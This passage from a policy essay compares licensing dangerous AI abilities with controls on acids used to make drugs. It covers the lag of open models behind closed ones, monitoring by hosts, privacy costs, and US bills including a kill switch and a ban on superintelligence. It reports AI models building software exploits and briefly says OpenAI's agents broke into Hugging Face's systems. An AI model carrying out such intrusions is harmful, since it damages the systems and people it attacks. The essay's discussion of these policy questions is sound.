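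Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. For cybersecurity, AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the newer GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of a closed model about six months older. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post comparing results on 17 tests, gives the longest estimate.

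| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
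| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public test scores overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because some developers train on the questions. The true gap may therefore be closer to the longer estimates. Closed developers also have stronger models that they have not released, and measuring the gap from public releases omits them.

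A restriction on one dangerous ability would probably last about as long as open models take to catch up. The House chairmen report that in September an American developer judged Z.ai's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, five months after Anthropic first gave a restricted group access to Mythos Preview. American developers have a commercial interest in warnings about Chinese open models, and AISI cautions that its own results do not predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. Still, five months is in line with the other estimates.

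A new AI ability starts out like permanganate, with few sellers and no good substitute, but within a year it may be closer to acid. Vetted access cannot keep an ability scarce for long. A licence for an ability should probably lapse once open models have it, unless there is evidence that the licence still stops people who could not run an open model themselves. Without that evidence, keeping the licence would mostly burden honest users, as the limits on cold medicine came to do.

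### A product that changes with each release

An official who approves an acid buyer knows what the buyer will receive for years to come, but successive AI models from one company can differ greatly in capability. Anthropic had its Opus 4.6 model, released in February 2026, try several hundred times to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, released in April, that model succeeded 181 times.

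Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, so regulators could not have timed a review for its release by following the usual rate of progress. A Colombian acid certificate can last five years, and five years ago neither ChatGPT nor Claude existed. Regulators would need to review an AI licence at every major release, or write it to cover a specific ability instead of a product.

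It is better to license the dangerous ability than the whole model, because a model has many abilities. If a supplier refuses to sell a chemistry student nitric acid, the student can still buy its other products. If a company refused the same student access to its model, the student would also lose help with essays, translation and programming. A developer can avoid this by checking only the people who want the dangerous ability, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though its filters block some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones.

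Regulators could not assume that open models lag equally on every ability. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months in reading photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, compared with four months in general. Licences for biology and hacking might therefore need to end at quite different times.

### What the seller of a hosted model can do

The strongest models still come from a few companies. In the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on a widely used index were all closed. The developer of a closed model processes every request and can close an account within minutes. It can also repair a weak safeguard for every customer at once, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options when they publish a model's parameters.

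An acid seller has to find out as much as possible about a buyer before delivery, because it cannot see how the acid is used afterwards. An AI company can see how customers use its system, so it can start with a fairly light check on most of them and will soon have better evidence of what they want. Regulators should therefore put less effort into checks before access for AI than for acids. Long application forms for ordinary accounts would copy a part of the acid system that exists only because sellers lack this evidence.

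The government could also have the power to withdraw access. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order would work well against a model that exists only on its developer's computers. If the model were open-weight, the order would close the developer's own service, but every downloaded copy would keep running. When a company can identify the misusers, closing their accounts is the better tool because honest customers keep their access.

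Some control is possible over open-weight models too, because many people rent them from hosting companies instead of running them at home. AISI used third-party hosts for its tests. A host can see requests and close accounts, so a law could give it the same duties as the developer of a closed model. That would stop people who lack the skill or money to set up their own server. But hosts can be in any country, and anyone can start one with a downloaded model and some rented chips, so they look more like acid suppliers than like the few leading AI companies.

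### The privacy cost

A seller that can see how people use its product can learn a lot about them. An AI company's records can include a patient's symptoms, a firm's unreleased software or a lawyer's notes on a client. So few people misuse AI that nearly everything a monitoring system scans comes from people who have done nothing wrong.

Stored conversations may also be used for other purposes. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI, which news publishers were suing over copyright, to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order was unrelated to catching misuse, but it applied even to conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that autumn. A law that required every AI company to store conversations for years would give courts, police and thieves many more opportunities to obtain them.

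Monitoring could also drive customers away from the models that companies can watch. AISI lists private hosting, with no data going back to the developer, as one benefit of open-weight models. The House chairmen found that American firms chose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and performance, so there is little evidence so far that privacy is driving the switch. But a hospital or law firm that had to let a supplier keep its conversations would have a good reason to consider switching.

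These drawbacks are easier to justify for a narrow group than for everyone. A security firm that asks for help attacking its clients' systems gets something valuable in return for letting the AI company keep its data, and it can decline. Misusers are also more common among such applicants. For general users, automatic screening with short storage seems about as far as a company should go, with a person reading a conversation only after a serious warning sign. This arrangement would miss some slow, careful misuse, which is a real drawback.

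A government licence for AI could also let officials see users' conversations, which reveal far more than Colombia's acid records do. A licensing law ought to require a court order before officials read them.

### The dispute over licensing

The best-known call for licensing AI came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". That summer, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing would probably fail or backfire, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways". Congress did not adopt a licensing system.

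The most ambitious current proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban "superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's office, defines the term to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

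The sponsors say they want to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Some AI company employees support them. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

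*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill as a permit system. The head of the new department could decide what counts as "advanced" and adjust the threshold as the technology changes. AI companies would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, which, read literally, might include customers' conversations. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of September 2026. Democrats have since won a majority, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will support the bill. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

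The acid rules offer these advocates little support because those rules address a different danger. Acid does not act on its own, so officials check the buyer. Sanders and Casar fear the AI system itself, whoever is using it, and would license the company that builds it. The lapsed American programme for high-risk chemical sites is a closer precedent because it regulated the sites that could cause a disaster rather than their customers.

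Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, doubts that officials could define what they were licensing. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) thinks a catastrophe caused by AI is unlikely and prefers to apply existing laws sector by sector. He responds to a proposal that companies test internal models before using them to build the next generation by asking "who sets the criteria, and who decides whether a model is safe enough". The drug-chemical system partly addresses this by having a board of experts assess a substance and governments vote on it. That works because a chemical stays the same while they deliberate. AI models change quickly, so an AI regulator would need a much faster procedure. A weakness of Lorica's approach is that sector laws bind banks and hospitals but not criminal hackers, who belong to no regulated sector.

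A draft Senate bill would rely less on advance permission. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Like the American penalty for recklessly supplying drug makers, the duty of care would apply only after harm had occurred, which is presumably why the negotiators added the power to block.

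### Gatekeepers and defences

Some critics worry more about who would control access than about definitions. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares the present AI market with the period when one company tried to own "the front door to the web". Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives examples of people building or using AI without asking permission, including a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for the Māori language and farmers in East Africa diagnosing cassava diseases on their phones.

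These examples are good arguments against licensing everyone, but they involve small, specialised models that a rule for the most capable systems would not cover. Mozilla's concern is stronger where the threshold can move, as in the Sanders bill, because a later official could lower it until it covered such projects. A licence can also protect large companies from competition, since they can afford the lawyers. But leaving the vetting to AI companies also concentrates power, and a law could at least give rejected applicants a right of appeal.

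Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limits on who has powerful AI are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few companies. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work regardless of who has the technology. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the protection in email filters and similar tools rather than in the model.

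A single email, like a single order of acid, gives little indication of its purpose. Email filters also work against messages written with open-weight models. But an AI company can see many emails from the same customer, and thousands written under different names look less like ordinary marketing.

Open models may also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics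 in a week and a hospital cannot.

Epoch AI's tests support Papadatos's position, at least in the short run. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Faster updates would help, as would limiting the strongest tools to vetted defenders for a few months. Delay and defence therefore work better together than either side suggests, since a delay achieves nothing if hospitals do not use it to fix their systems.

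So far, this delay has little legal backing in the United States. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones. Mozilla says the US government considered banning open-weight models and decided against it.

### Historical analogies

People on every side of this dispute tend to compare AI with whichever past technology suits their case. Those who fear catastrophe often choose nuclear weapons, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, and Mozilla compares it with the early web. In *AI is Like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected dozens of such comparisons and warned that they shape policy, often without anyone examining where they fail.

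In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), written for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer examined what made past controls work, using nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as cases. He concluded that nuclear-style controls might suit AI systems that are very dangerous and need large physical resources that governments can monitor. By that standard, the comparison with acids holds better for training a leading model, which takes a great many chips, than for running a finished one.

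The House chairmen's report compares Chinese AI models with Huawei network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. The carriers bought it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The economic part of the comparison looks sound, since Airbnb and DoorDash say Chinese models attract them for the same reasons. But the chairmen concede that an AI model is not like a radio on a cell tower, which someone can find and take down. DoorDash thinks it could replace most of its Chinese models fairly easily and would need about six months for one of them, but nobody can estimate how long it would take to remove copies whose owners do not want to be found.
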